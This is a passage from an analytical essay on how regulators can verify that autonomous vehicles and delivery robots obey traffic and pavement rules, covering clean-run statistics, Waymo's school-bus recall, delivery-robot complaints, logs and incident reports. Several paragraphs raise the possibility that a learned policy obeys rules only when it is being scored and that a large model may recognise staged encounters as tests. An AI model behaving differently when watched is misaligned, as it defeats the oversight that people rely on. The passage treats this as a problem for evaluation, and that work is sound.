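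The argument might also seem to count against licensing human drivers. A driving examiner cannot distinguish a careful learner from one who is careful only in front of examiners, yet the state licenses both. Baum and colleagues would point out that later punishment affects a person, while a policy loses nothing by being retrained. But the law can still punish the company that runs the robot. A company that could lose its permit has a reason to find out how its robots behave on ordinary trips, provided that someone outside the company can detect violations.

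They propose making the forbidden action unavailable, using a fixed guard that engineers can verify. A shield that keeps the robot out of the road at a red light works the same whether or not the policy predicts that its actions will be scored. They want the guard to be symbolic, with learned components only where it must interpret the scene. They leave vague rules to human oversight, so much of the duty to give notice would still depend on training.

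### How many clean runs are enough?

If a policy breaks a rule on a fraction q of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a violation is (1 − q)ⁿ. To find the largest q that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean runs, the company can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about one in 100. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 clean runs.

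| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100, no violations seen | 300 |
| Below 1 in 1,000, no violations seen | 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000, no violations seen | 30,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000, one violation seen | 47,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000, none seen, but the scorer catches only 30 per cent | 100,000 |

The delivery company Coco runs 50 to 100 robots in Santa Monica, according to WSOC-TV's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*. A fleet of that size would take one to two months to make 30,000 trips if each robot made ten trips a day. A simulator could run that many trips much faster, but the result would bound the violation rate only in the simulator.

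Trips are also the wrong unit for many duties. If one trip in 100 includes a person who objects to being filmed, 30,000 trips contain only about 300 objections. The bound is then one in 10,000 per trip but only one in 100 per objection, and the rate per objection is the one that matters to the person objecting. The company could reach the same bound by staging 300 objections, as long as it knows how often real ones occur and its actors object as real people do. But staged encounters are also the ones that a large model is most likely to recognise as tests.

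Independent trials are hard to obtain. Thirty thousand trips along one street in June repeat the same conditions, so they are weak evidence of how the policy will behave in a crowded market in December.

Software updates weaken the evidence further, since the clean runs came from the old version. A company that needs two months to collect 30,000 trips but releases new software every month never finishes testing a version before replacing it. It can choose to rerun just the tests that a change might affect, but then it has to predict which ones those are.

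### Cars that passed stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Waymo's cars broke this rule repeatedly from September 2025, and the company explained one cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software has features that keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the update, the software sometimes misclassified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The features had not caused this behaviour before the update.

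Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring. On 22 September, one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then went on. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report about a car that had driven around a stopped bus near children who were getting off. Waymo installed a fix on all its cars between 5 and 17 November and formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. The fix in effect ranked two rules, so that the software no longer puts keeping out of the way ahead of staying stopped for a bus.

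School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin school district counted five more violations after Waymo described its updates in a letter of 5 November, though some cars may not yet have had the fix. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school, and Waymo refused. In early December the district lent seven buses for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the total was 24.

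A violation on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. No change to the car's reward would have corrected the assistant's answer.

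On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

That claim is hard to assess without a count of encounters. In January, Waymo's safety chief said its cars handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). If "thousands" meant 3,000, the 12 citations over seven weeks would be about one per 1,750 encounters. Twenty school weeks without a violation would then put an upper limit of about one in 20,000 on the later rate. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone records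 it, and Waymo has probably changed its software since March.

Waymo has also said that its cars did better than human drivers around school buses after the November update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The claim may be right, since the Austin district's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety engineer Koopman objects that a good general record doesn't excuse a danger to schoolchildren that the company knows about and could avoid. The law supports him to the extent that the duty to stop has no exception for better-than-average drivers.

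Waymo's recall report doesn't mention reinforcement learning or identify which parts of the software were learned, so the case is weak evidence about policies trained on reward. It is better evidence about updates, since a change to one component made an old feature break the law. The cars passed buses with cameras mounted on them, so nothing in the case suggests that they obeyed only when they were being scored.

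### Delivery robots that blocked or struck people

The evidence on pavement robots consists mostly of complaints. Chicago resident John Roberts started a petition to suspend them, which had about 4,400 signatures when MyJoyOnline reported on it. Roberts says people often step into the street to get out of a robot's way. He also cites reports of robots blocking emergency vehicles and of collisions and injuries, including a person struck by a robot's safety flag. A councillor in Glendale, California, says he saw a "stand-off" between a robot and an elderly person, and broken-down robots obstructing the pavement. WSOC-TV reports that robots have hit glass bus shelters, and that two in Miami blocked each other until one backed out.

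Starship Technologies says its delivery robots are perfectly safe and programmed to be careful. The official who manages Santa Monica's programme says complaints there are rare. Neither a petition nor a lack of complaints measures how often robots obstruct people, since most people who step aside probably never report it.

These accounts don't explain how the robots came to behave as they did, but training could produce the stand-off. If simulated pedestrians always dodge, a policy learns that it can keep going. Its training then hasn't covered an elderly man who cannot step aside quickly. The engineers could include pedestrians who never give way, and penalise the robot whenever it forces someone off the pavement.

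Cities have mostly responded by restricting where robots may go. Chicago has banned them from two small areas, San Francisco limits them to less busy districts, and Toronto has prohibited them on pavements since 2021. Glendale's council was considering a temporary ban. A city can check such limits from position data without judging how a robot behaved. West Hollywood's new contract with operators also regulates conduct, with penalties for violating disability-access rules as well as for leaving the permitted area.

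### What tests, logs and incident reports can establish

A test can establish how often a robot breaks a rule only under the test's conditions. The Austin trial, for example, lasted four hours and used seven borrowed buses. It could check whether the cars recognised lights and stop arms, but it could hardly cover every kind of traffic around a real bus, or the chance that a remote assistant would give a wrong answer.

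Logs can help establish why a violation happened. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. For each incident, it also requested video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until 30 seconds after it, along with the car's planned path, its predictions about other road users and any remote assistance. Without the remote assistance record, the 12 January violation would have looked like the August fault, because in both a car stopped for a bus and then drove on.

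A delivery robot's operator should keep the same kinds of record. However, a log cannot show whether a passer-by understood a notice, and even a log of every input to a neural network may not show why the network produced one action rather than another. The operator also has to keep the records until someone asks for them. NHTSA sent its request 72 days after the first known violation. An operator that erased its street video after 72 hours would have had no video of that violation left, unless an employee had put it on hold.

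Incident reports depend on somebody noticing harm. A Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, and NHTSA opened an investigation five days later. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists a mandatory crash report as the trigger. For the school-bus investigation, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists media reports. Baum and colleagues argue more generally that monitoring in the field reveals only harms that are large enough to surface and that someone attributes to the system.

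This is a serious gap for most of a pavement robot's duties. Someone filmed without notice doesn't know to complain, and nobody outside the company can see whether a clip has been kept past its deadline. The Austin violations came to light largely because the district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses for other reasons. A city could get comparable evidence about filming notices by sending inspectors to walk past the robots. If the robots could not recognise the inspectors and gave proper notice on all of 300 independent passes, the city could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below about one in 100.
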